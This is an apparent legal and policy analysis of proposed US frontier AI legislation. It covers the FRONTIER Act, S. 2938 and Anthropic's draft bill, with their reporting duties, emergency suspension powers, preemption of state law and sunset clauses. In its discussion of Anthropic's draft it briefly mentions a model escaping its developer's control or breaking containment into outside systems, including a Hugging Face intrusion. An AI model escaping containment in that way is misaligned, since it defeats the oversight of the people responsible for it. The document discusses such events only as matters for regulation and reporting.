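A transparency report under the FRONTIER Act would mostly contain facts about the developer's own product, and the developer would not have to agree with the government that its model was dangerous. The report is therefore closer to the line missing from the lawyer's advertisement than to the clinic notice. But it is not an advertisement, and the Supreme Court has not settled how far *Zauderer* extends beyond preventing deception. The federal appeals court in Washington has accepted other purposes, such as telling shoppers which country their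 meat came from.

Some of the disclosures under the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would be easier to challenge in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because this forced them to express opinions on contested political questions. Developers would have a better case against an FTC rule that made them explain what counts as election misinformation than against one that made them report how accurately a model answers questions about voting dates, since it would be hard to argue that an accuracy figure is an opinion.

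Elon Musk's xAI has challenged a similar duty in California, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its alleged trade secrets only in general terms. The decision was preliminary and does not bind other courts, but it suggests that a developer challenging a federal reporting law on trade-secret grounds would need to identify which secret a particular disclosure would reveal.

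Confidential reports raise fewer problems because the company does not have to address the public, but courts can still strike down a requirement to file them. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities confidentially give the state their major donors' names, in part because officials rarely used the lists. The case concerned freedom of association, which a laboratory test hardly involves. Still, a court would probably view a reporting requirement less favorably if officials collected thousands of pages of test logs and never read them.

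#### Trade secrets

Developers could also argue that the government was taking their property. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which a chemical company objected to the government's use and disclosure of data it had submitted to register pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for what it takes. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended largely on what the law had promised when it submitted the data:

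| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of confidentiality | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Disclosure could be a taking |
| From October 1978 | Companies knew that the government could use and disclose much of the data | No taking |

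The usual remedy was compensation, so the company could not simply block disclosure.

The FRONTIER Act is consistent with this decision. Developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish, and officials must protect the incident and internal-use reports they receive. If the Commerce Department published a secret it had promised to protect, the developer would have a strong claim for compensation. Section 705 of the DPA guarantees less confidentiality because it has an exception for national defense.

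Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is more exposed to a takings claim because it makes no express promise to keep secret what the Energy Department collects. The government could argue that developers, like Monsanto after 1978, would know the terms before they handed anything over. But *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) weakens that argument. The Court held that selling raisins is not a special privilege that the government can grant in return for part of the crop, and it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products. A model that can help someone build a weapon is closer to the pesticides in *Monsanto*, but an ordinary model that exceeds 10^26 operations may not be. If a court found that the department had taken the weights, the government could owe the developer a very large sum, since the weights may be the most valuable thing the company owns.

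#### The Under Secretary's appointment

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the new Under Secretary for AI Security. The Constitution allows this only for inferior officers; the President must nominate all others, and the Senate must confirm them. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges had too much power for inferior officers because no superior in the executive branch could review their decisions. The Under Secretary would write binding rules and license the independent verification organizations, and the bill does not expressly let the Secretary overrule those decisions. A court might find that the Secretary's general control of the department is enough supervision. The sponsors could avoid the problem by adding a sentence that lets the Secretary review the Under Secretary's decisions, or by requiring Senate confirmation.

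### Preemption of state laws

An executive order cannot override a state law on its own. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a President cannot make such law without authority from Congress. Trump's December 2025 order therefore relied on lawsuits, pressure over funding and possible action by federal agencies. Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws itself. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

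The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubted that a court would confine the override to the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. He proposed a one-to-one exchange in which Congress would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with federal rules on the same subjects.

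Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act comes close to that. Under the House text, states may not adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, or incident reports to governments. The table draws on this text and on accounts of the state laws by the Future of Privacy Forum and CSIS.

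| State requirement | California | New York | Illinois | Likely effect of section 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework and model reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Federal rule replaces it |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Federal 72-hour rule replaces it |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Required | Federal rule replaces it |
| Regular filing on ownership | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
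| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | State rule survives |

Under the FRONTIER Act, California would gain a faster deadline for incident reports. Illinois would lose a general audit requirement but get yearly federal audits of companies above the Act's revenue and spending thresholds. The survival of whistleblower laws would matter because the Act has no whistleblower protection of its own. California's law on training data would probably survive too, since its disclosures do not mainly concern catastrophic risk.

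#### Ambiguities in section 9

The word "new" is ambiguous. If it means "adopted after the Act", the California law would survive because it is already in force, and section 9 would do very little. The sponsors more likely meant obligations beyond the federal ones. Then a state could keep a rule identical to the federal one and enforce it with its own penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Much of the wording in the state and federal transparency rules is already similar, so the question of whether a state can enforce a matching rule could arise often.

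Section 9 also covers disclosure but not every safety duty behind it. A state might not be able to make a developer publish its tests for biological weapons, but it could argue that it could still make the developer run them. That would be an odd result for a bill meant to spare companies from conflicting state rules, because running a test costs more than publishing one. A developer could reply that such a law interferes with the federal scheme as a whole, and a court might agree.

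The override of state incident reporting applies to "an AI model" of any size, whereas the federal duty to report covers only frontier models. If thieves stole the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the developer would not have to report the theft under the FRONTIER Act, and section 9 would probably prevent a state from requiring a report.

Section 9 could also stop states from enforcing their own rules months before the federal ones took effect. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, section 9 would apply immediately, because the bill sets no later starting date for it. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August 2027 to set up the channel for incident reports, and existing developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a federal framework. Delaying section 9 until each federal duty began would solve this.

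Under Trahan's November version, New York or Illinois could keep a stronger requirement, but a developer might still face several different sets of rules.

### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Under subsection (l), this would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, "including the President", to restrict a model on that ground. Officials could not rely on another statute unless it expressly referred to section 8. A restriction imposed in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

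A President could not bind himself or his successors like this by executive order, since any of them could revoke it. To decide how far Congress can bind them, courts would turn to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike. Five years earlier, Congress had considered giving Presidents a similar power and decided against it. The Supreme Court ruled that Truman had acted unlawfully.

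Courts now treat a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson as the main guide to disputes over presidential power. Jackson thought a President's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the action and uncertain when Congress had been silent. A President who acts against the will of Congress has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress can validly limit.

When the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026, it claimed that Congress had given it the authority to do so under the export-control laws. Bullock called that authority "potentially legally questionable". If subsection (l) had been in force and officials had acted because of an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have acted against an express prohibition. The President would then have needed a constitutional power of his own that Congress could not limit. Truman had no such power when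 he seized the steel mills during the Korean War. A President might have a somewhat stronger case for an order aimed only at foreign users, because he has more independent authority in foreign affairs.

A president has bypassed a similar clause before. In 1978 Congress made its surveillance statutes the exclusive means of conducting some kinds of wiretapping. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized surveillance outside those statutes, and his lawyers argued that Congress had implicitly allowed it by approving the use of military force. Congress responded in 2008 by requiring any exception to be express. The FRONTIER Act includes the same requirement, so a president could not rely on vague language in another law to claim an exception.

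The clause applies only if officials restrict a model "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so it is weaker when they give a different reason. Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited rules on foreign military intelligence, so the department could have argued that foreign access was its real concern. It could also have said that the danger was serious but not catastrophic. Officials would have to follow section 8 for the gravest dangers but might keep more discretion over lesser ones. The sponsors could address this by covering any restriction based on a model's dangerous capabilities.

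Informal pressure would also be difficult to stop. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Subsection (l) covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model, which might include such a request. But making a request unenforceable changes little, because compliance is already voluntary.

The exclusivity clause would preserve the government's older powers to collect information. If the DPA were in force, a President could still use section 705 to ask a developer for the full test logs that the FRONTIER Act does not require. But even if he feared an imminent catastrophe, he could not make the developer hold back its model until it answered, because that would be "conditioning" the model's deployment.

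## Who reads the reports and who can act on them

Suppose the large frontier developer from the earlier example, which has earned $200 million and spent $3 billion on AI over 36 months, tests a new model on 1 September 2028. It finds that even with safeguards on, the model gives novices material help toward a biological weapon. The developer still plans to release the model on 15 October. The table shows what would happen to this finding under each of four regimes if that regime were in force at the time.

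| | 2023 order | June 2026 order | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the finding | Commerce Department | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers it | Energy Department, if it asks or finds the danger itself | The public and the Commerce Department |
| When | About mid-November, on BIS's proposed schedule | No deadline | When the Secretary of Energy requests the material | By 15 October |
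| Penalty for withholding it | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison, under the DPA | None | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day |
| Who may stop the release | Nobody under the order | Nobody under the order | Nobody, if the developer has cooperated | Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent; a court, if the release breaks the company's framework |
| Who reviews that decision | No decision to review | No decision to review | Ordinary courts, with no special procedure | Commerce hearing, then federal courts in Washington |

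### The finding under each regime

Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report red-team results on dangers that included biological weapons. But under the quarterly schedule that BIS proposed, the company would send a short notice on 15 October and would not answer detailed questions until about a month later, when the model was already on sale. Any answers it gave after its July notice would probably predate the test. Section 4.2 of the order also did not require an official to review the answers.

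Trump's June 2026 order provides no way to report the finding, because its benchmarks measure only hacking ability. A company with a CAISI agreement might tell CAISI's testers, or the testers might discover the danger themselves, but the company would still decide whether to go ahead. To stop it, the government would have to rely on another power, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic.

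Under S. 2938, a developer that found its model dangerous would not have to volunteer the finding, but it would have to supply materials when the Secretary of Energy asked. The U.S. Senate text mentions "detailed information" about the system but does not list the developer's own safety tests. The Department of Energy might find the danger in its own testing, but the developer could still release the model. A developer accused of failing to cooperate would have to defend itself in an ordinary court while the fine grew by at least $1 million a day. The bill does not specify who would bring the case or allow a lower fine for an honest mistake.

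The FRONTIER Act would make the finding public, because the company's transparency report must include the results of each risk assessment made under its framework. However, the company could wait until the morning of the release to publish the report. It would not have to warn the Commerce Department earlier, since a dangerous ability found in a test is not a critical safety incident. Its quarterly summary might not mention the finding either, because the summary covers risks from internal use and this model is dangerous mainly when people outside the company use it. Under Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, by contrast, the company would have to report the ability by 8 September, if Commerce had designated it.

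A very large developer would find it harder to keep the danger from officials. Its licensed assessor (IVO) would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of determining that the model had inadequate safeguards and posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company in the example is too small to need an IVO.

Under the House bill, the Under Secretary must review every incident report and internal-use summary that a developer submits. The Under Secretary has no similar duty to review the unredacted copy of a transparency report, so the details the company redacted could go unread.

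The Attorney General could also use the company's own framework to try to stop the release. Suppose the framework says that the company will not release a model that helps novices make biological weapons until its safeguards prevent this. Large developers must comply with their frameworks, so the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction without having to show that the risk was imminent. This would work only if the company had made a clear commitment, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. The minimum requirements that the Under Secretary must issue could limit this vagueness.

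### Penalties for failing to report

A developer that breaks the FRONTIER Act's transparency and reporting rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The company in the example earns about $180,000 a day, so the maximum would be more than five days' revenue for each day of delay. A company with revenue of $30 billion a year would earn $1 million in less than 20 minutes. Because the cap does not rise with revenue, it would deter the richest developers least. Operating without the required registration would cost a large developer only $10,000 a day.

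Very large developers would also face the $1 million penalty if they refused their IVO access, missed a deadline for responding to the IVO or misled officials about its findings. They would not be penalized just for rejecting the IVO's advice, although the Under Secretary could write rules that require some corrections. An IVO that lied in a report could lose its license, but the bill sets no fine for lying.

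### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary could tailor each order to particular users, purposes or safeguards. In the biological example, an order could let vaccine laboratories use the model but keep it from the public, or block the release until the company added a filter for dangerous virology questions.

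#### The finding required

The Secretary must find that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", which the sponsors define as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to be near but not the disaster itself. The Secretary could then act against a model two weeks from release without evidence that anyone was planning an attack. The company could reply that a risk is not imminent until somebody is likely to misuse the model soon. Courts would have to choose between these readings, and under the company's reading the Secretary could rarely use the power before a release.

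A developer could not easily defend itself by arguing that its competitors' models pose the same risks. The bill excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model. When the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic argued that several other models could find the same software flaws. That argument would probably be weaker under section 8.

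The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant testing methods, the department must first apply them and attach the results. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a department that has published none could skip the technical assessment. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary but can reject the advice.

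#### Notice, hearing and court review

The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to be heard and fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent to wait, the Secretary must explain why in writing and give the developer a chance to fix the problem promptly after the order is issued. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so a few hours might be enough.

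Suppose an employee tells the department about the biological finding in late September, and the Secretary serves a provisional order on 2 October:

1. **2 October:** The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. It describes the danger and the restrictions, explains how the company can get them lifted and, if the problem can be fixed, says how.
2. **By 12 October:** The company can apply for an expedited hearing.
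3. **By 11 November:** If the company applied on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide. The department must show the company all the information it relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
4. **By 16 November:** The Secretary must issue a final order, with the full written finding, or the provisional order lapses.
5. **After a final order:** The company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. Either side can appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days of the judgment.

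The hearing has limited independence because the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, judges the Secretary's own order. The court can overturn a final order that is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges would mainly ask whether the Secretary followed the law and reasoned sensibly from the evidence, and would not decide for themselves whether the model was dangerous. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

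Except on constitutional grounds, courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. A Secretary could therefore suspend a model for several weeks, let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence in court. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, less time than a provisional order could last. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, which limits the abuse, but a few weeks off the market at launch could seriously harm a company. The sponsors could close this gap by letting a judge review a provisional order within days.

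Still, this is far more protection than Anthropic had in June, when it received no written reasons and no hearing. A company could also apply at any time to have an emergency order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. The exclusivity clause is meant to stop officials from avoiding these steps by using another law.

#### Penalties and reach

Violating an emergency order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for failing to file a report. Anyone who willfully violated an order, or willfully directed someone else to, could face a criminal fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. The prison term might matter more to the executives of a rich company than either financial penalty.

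The order would also cover altered versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its answers. Otherwise, a company could evade it by fine-tuning the model slightly and renaming it. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly acted with them, but not an unconnected person who had already downloaded published weights, so the Secretary would have to act before an open-weight model was released.

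### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic wants a judge to rule before the government can halt a model. On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that the company had been pitching its own draft bill to lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic confirmed this the same day. The draft sets the same level of harm as the FRONTIER Act and requires the risk to be foreseeable and imminent, but the harm must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. As described, the draft would not let the government halt a model for helping someone make a nerve agent, whereas the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

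Suppose an outside evaluator reported an imminent risk in the biological example. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could not shut the model down on its own even if it agreed, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. It would first have to persuade a judge in the federal district court in Washington, and the model would stay on until it did. The FRONTIER Act would instead keep the model off while the department and the developer argued the case.

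Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. His reasons appear, along with harsher reactions from others, in the newsletter thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock objects that the draft has a narrower shutdown power and gives officials almost no authority to write rules. He also notes that evaluators would only have to register with the government, whereas IVOs need a license. Developers could then hire whoever offered the cheapest and least troublesome review.

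Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, thinks it might be harder to get a court order under the draft than under existing law. He says that Commerce would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider harm to the developer but would not be told to consider harm to the public. In the biological example, the company could argue that a better filter would be enough, and the department would have to prove it wrong while the model was on sale.

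Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He wants courts to act quickly, as they can in workplace emergencies, and accepts that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, in the same newsletter, thezvi, includes his statement and a rebuttal. It points out that judges can temporarily restrain imminent workplace dangers without first notifying the employer, and argues that frontier models are far more dangerous than ordinary workplaces.

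Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls or other national-security powers. That is hard to reconcile with press accounts that it would bar every other agency and officer from suspending a model. If the government could still use export controls to suspend a model, it could repeat what it did in June, and the judge's role would matter much less.

Bullock acknowledges that Anthropic has a reason for caution, since a President who disliked a particular company could abuse emergency powers and flexible rules. The Fable episode makes this more than a theoretical worry. But Congress could require a judge's approval without also requiring proof that nothing else would work. It could let the Secretary suspend a model for a few days and require a judge to approve any longer suspension under a less demanding test. That would prevent a dangerous release without letting the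 Secretary alone block a company's model for weeks.

The draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in other respects. In The Standard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, a company spokesperson said developers would have to test their most powerful models, which the House bill does not clearly require. Baker Botts lists whistleblower protection among the draft's terms. Bullock prefers the draft's rules on auditors' access to information, and Cimino says it requires a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. That requirement would cover the Hugging Face intrusion more clearly than the undefined phrase "loss of control" does.

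Critics think Anthropic offered too much for too little. Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress should override state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework the company published in June. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, says the draft does not meet that standard and is weaker than some existing state laws on internal use and reporting deadlines. Cimino has promised to revise the override and has said states should keep an important role in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

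### What Congress, the states and the public would see

The FRONTIER Act would send its most sensitive documents to different readers:

| Document | Opted-in state attorneys general | Congress | Public | Express exemption from public-records requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Yes | Anonymized yearly summary | No | No |
| Internal-use summary | Yes | No | No | No |
| Transparency report | Public version | Public version | Yes, with redactions | No |
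| IVO assessment | Yes | Public version | Yes, with redactions | Yes |
| Provisional emergency order | No | Within 3 days | No | No |
| Final emergency order | Public version | Within 3 days | Yes, with redactions | No |

Congress would learn most about emergency orders. Within three days of issuing or renewing one, the Secretary would have to send a copy, the reasons and any technical assessment to the Commerce and Judiciary Committees in the Senate and the Energy and Commerce and Judiciary Committees in the House. The Secretary would also have to notify these committees within seven days of an order ending, and report to them at least twice a year on the use of the power. The public would see final orders but not necessarily provisional ones, so the committees might be the only outsiders able to question a brief suspension.

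Congress would see much less of what developers report. From 1 January 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, without company names or other sensitive details. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, officials might have to leave out a great deal to keep readers from guessing which company was involved. The summary would not include the biological finding, because that finding is not an incident.

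The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would also report each year on how many IVOs there are, whether they have enough capacity and how independent they are from AI companies. These reports could reveal a shortage of assessors or an unhealthy reliance on a few clients. The bill does not direct the office to check the quality of individual assessments or whether Commerce officials acted on them.

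State attorneys general who opted in would routinely see more than Congress. They would receive incident reports, internal-use summaries and IVO assessments, apparently without redactions. They could also sue developers for the same $1 million penalties and for injunctions, usually after notifying the US Attorney General. A federal suit over the same violation would block or pause theirs, but their power to sue would give the public some protection if the Justice Department were unwilling to act.

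Letting states opt in also creates more places from which secrets can leak. If 30 states opted in, 30 more offices would hold accounts of how thieves had stolen a developer's weights. The Under Secretary could require secure transmission, but the bill does not address state public-records laws.

The federal exemption is narrow too, covering only the IVO material that the Under Secretary receives under section 5. Incident reports and internal-use summaries come under section 4, so for those, companies would have to rely on the existing protection for confidential business information. The section 5 exemption may also be defective, because the bill cites only the Freedom of Information Act as a whole. Since 2009 that act has required new secrecy provisions to cite the specific paragraph that permits them.

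Neither executive order gave Congress a right to any reports from developers. Committees could request or subpoena documents, but members first had to know there was something to ask for. In June 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo wrote to the Commerce Department about the restrictions on Anthropic's models six days after they began. Under section 8, the four committees would have received the order and the preliminary reasons for it within three days.

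Congress would learn more about the biological finding under S. 2938 than under any of the other three regimes. The Secretary of Energy must analyze the program's test results in a yearly plan, including whether models could help people make weapons, and the bill does not require the Secretary to withhold the developers' names. But if the department sent its plan in February, Congress might not learn about the model until four months after the model's release.

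## How each reporting duty begins and ends

The Commerce Department sent developers its compulsory survey 88 days after President Biden signed his order, and President Trump later revoked it with one signature. A statute takes longer to pass and to produce its first report. It is also harder to repeal, but a reporting duty in a statute can still end without a repeal vote.

### Start dates

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier-safety part of their June 2026 draft into the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* considers fast for Congress on any subject. Even so, most of a large developer's duties would begin long after enactment. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the U.S. House of Representatives text would give existing developers this schedule:

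| Duty | Who owes it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on each new model | Every frontier developer | 1 March 2027 |
| Incident reports | Every frontier developer | 1 March 2027, though Commerce has until 28 August to open a channel for them |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Within about three months of the channel opening |
| Framework, registration and hiring of an auditor | Large developers | 1 March 2028 |
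| Hiring of a licensed assessor (IVO) | Very large developers | A year after Commerce licenses the first IVO with room for a client |

The published frameworks would therefore arrive 21 months after the June draft.

Under these dates, a developer that released a model on 1 April 2027 would have to publish a transparency report but would not need a framework until March 2028. Reports in the first year could therefore leave out risk assessments, which the smallest developers could always omit. California already requires the largest developers to have frameworks, but a company could argue that a framework written for California doesn't count under the federal bill. The sponsors could settle this by amending the bill to accept any existing framework until the federal one is due.

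The rules may also be late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to take public comments and set minimum requirements for frameworks, while also setting up a new office. BIS, an established bureau, took 317 days after Biden's order to publish only a draft rule. If the Under Secretary finished in January 2028, companies would have about two months to adapt frameworks due on 1 March.

Start dates vary widely among the other bills. The duty in Warner's bill to give the NSA access would begin at enactment, while companies might not have to publish anything under H.R. 8094 for 15 months.

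### Revocation of an order

Trump revoked the executive order before BIS had finished its rule on quarterly reports. If BIS had issued a final rule, companies might have owed the reports for some time after Biden left office, because the rule also rested on other legal authorities and BIS would normally have needed a new round of public comments to repeal it.

A President who wanted the reports back could act as quickly as Trump did. A new order could lead to another survey within three months, as long as the Defense Production Act (DPA) was in force.

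Voluntary arrangements are even easier to end, because a company can stop taking part. Revoking Trump's June 2026 order would not cancel CAISI's testing agreements, which the developers made separately.

### Expiry of the underlying statute

The DPA has always had a sunset clause. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950, an average of more than one every 18 months. More recently, Congress has renewed it for longer periods. Laws passed in 2009, 2014 and 2018 set expiry dates in 2014, 2019 and 2025 respectively, according to the amendment history in PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense*.

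Since September 2025, Congress has passed only short extensions of the Defense Production Act. The table draws on the 2025 and 2026 editions of *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, and on press accounts of the latest extension.

| Law that extended the DPA | Passed | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Annual defense bill | 2018 | 30 September 2025, after which the DPA lapsed |
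| Stopgap funding law | November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Annual defense bill | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law | September 2026 | Probably 11 December 2026 |

*Defense Production Act Lapse* (2025), by the law firm Haynes Boone, says the lapse ended most of the government's powers under the Act while lawmakers were still debating its scope. According to Inside Government Contracts (2025), agencies could not make new DPA awards until Congress acted, but contractors generally kept working on awards that already had funding.

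If Biden's reporting scheme had survived, the DPA's lapse would have complicated it. Under the schedule BIS proposed, a quarterly notice would have been due on 15 October 2025, two weeks after the DPA expired. Officials could have relied on the two-year grace period in section 705, but companies could have disputed that.

The Congressional Research Service notes that four sections of the DPA never expire. They include section 708, the antitrust defense for voluntary agreements, but not section 705. A long lapse could therefore leave the government able to help AI companies coordinate their safety work but unsure whether it could compel them to report on it.

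It is not entirely clear when the DPA next expires. Trump signed the latest extension on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), or on 3 September, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The Trucker lists defense production among the programs the law extends but gives no separate date for the DPA. The law funds the government until 11 December. It also extends a law on sharing information about cyberattacks until that day, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). If the DPA has the same deadline, it has one week left as of 4 December 2026.

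Disputes over how the administration uses the DPA could complicate its next renewal, and so could affect whether the Commerce Department can ask AI developers how they protect their model weights. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the administration announced $42 million in October for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. In *The Defense Production Act*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries.

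### Sunset clauses

Under the Senate text of S. 2938, the Energy Department's testing program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The department could then no longer demand developers' model weights, and it would no longer have to send Congress a yearly plan. It could apparently keep the weights it had already collected.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not specify whether its ban on deployment would end with the program. Read literally, it would stop every developer from releasing a frontier model after 2034, since nobody can participate in a program that no longer exists. A court would probably reject that reading, but the sponsors could rule it out by adding one sentence.

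The program would last seven years, and the department's first recommendations would be due within 360 days. Congress would then have about six years to act on them and replace the program with permanent rules.

In the Great American AI Act draft, the three-year limit applied to the broadest limits on state law as well as to the transparency and audit duties. It matters a good deal whether these two parts expire together:

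| | Limits on state law expire | Limits on state law continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal reporting duties expire** | States can enforce their own rules again (June draft) | Neither Congress's law nor the states' laws require the reports |
| **Federal reporting duties continue** | Developers may owe both federal and state reports | Developers owe mainly federal reports (FRONTIER Act) |

Under the June draft, the federal duties and the limits on state laws would have expired together, so a developer that disliked state laws had a reason to support renewal. If only the federal duties had expired, developers would have had a strong reason to oppose renewing them, because they would then have had no duties to anyone. The FRONTIER Act sets no end date for either the duties or the limits.

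Its emergency orders do have time limits. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary of Commerce must make a new finding to renew a final order. In the earlier example, the Secretary issued a provisional order on 2 October 2028. A final order issued when that one expired, on 16 November, would last until 14 February 2029. The Secretary could keep the model off the market for 135 days before having to justify the restriction again.

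An emergency order would lapse unless the Secretary acted to keep it in force, while the reporting duties would continue until Congress ended them. This difference seems sensible because taking a model off the market costs a company far more than writing a report.

### Repeal

Repealing a statute takes the same votes as passing one, and 41 senators can usually block either. A reporting law enacted in 2027 could well survive in 2029 even if the majority opposed it.

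Agency rules are less secure because, under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majorities, with no filibuster, if the President signs the resolution. In February 2017, Congress and Trump used this procedure to cancel a rule that required oil, gas and mining companies to disclose their payments to governments. The 2010 statute that authorized the rule stayed in force, but the Securities and Exchange Commission took until December 2020 to adopt a weaker replacement.

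Under H.R. 8094, the FTC would write the disclosure requirements, so if Congress canceled the FTC's rule, companies would have nothing specific to disclose. The FRONTIER Act sets out its main reports in the statute itself. If Congress canceled the Under Secretary's rules, companies could write weaker frameworks but would still have to publish them.

Congress could also make the reports useless by not funding staff to read them. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no funding for the Under Secretary's office, and the bill's fees cover only the cost of registration. The June draft, by contrast, included money for CAISI.

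### Outdated thresholds

A duty can also stay in force but stop covering the models it was meant to cover. Suppose better training methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train in 2027 would take 1.5 × 10^26 in 2028 and 7.5 × 10^25 in 2029. A new company could then build a model as dangerous as the 2027 one without crossing the threshold of 10^26. The leading developers would still have to report, because they would probably be training much larger models, but companies a couple of years behind them could avoid reporting.

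This would be hard to fix, because officials could not lower the threshold in either the FRONTIER Act or S. 2938 without Congress.

An administration that disliked the FRONTIER Act could also end most of the reports by having the Under Secretary raise the Act's thresholds. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold a hundredfold, to 10^28 operations, few if any developers would remain covered. The change could take effect 180 days after publication, without a vote in Congress.

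The bill requires thresholds that cover models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk", so a court could overturn a threshold increase that ignored the evidence if somebody sued. The companies that no longer had to report would have no reason to sue, and members of the public might struggle to show that the change had harmed them personally. State attorneys general would have a better claim if they had opted in to receive the reports.

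### Arguments over sunsets

Because AI changes quickly, a law's definitions may become outdated, and an end date makes Congress reconsider them. An end date can also make compromise easier, because opponents are agreeing only to something temporary. Broadband Breakfast suggests that Obernolte and Trahan chose a three-year limit on state laws, instead of the ten years the Senate had rejected, to make their proposal politically workable.

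The DPA's sunset worked as intended in 1953, when Congress kept the parts of the Act it still wanted without having to repeal the rest. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress renewed three of the Act's seven titles and let the others expire, including the powers to requisition property and to control prices and wages.

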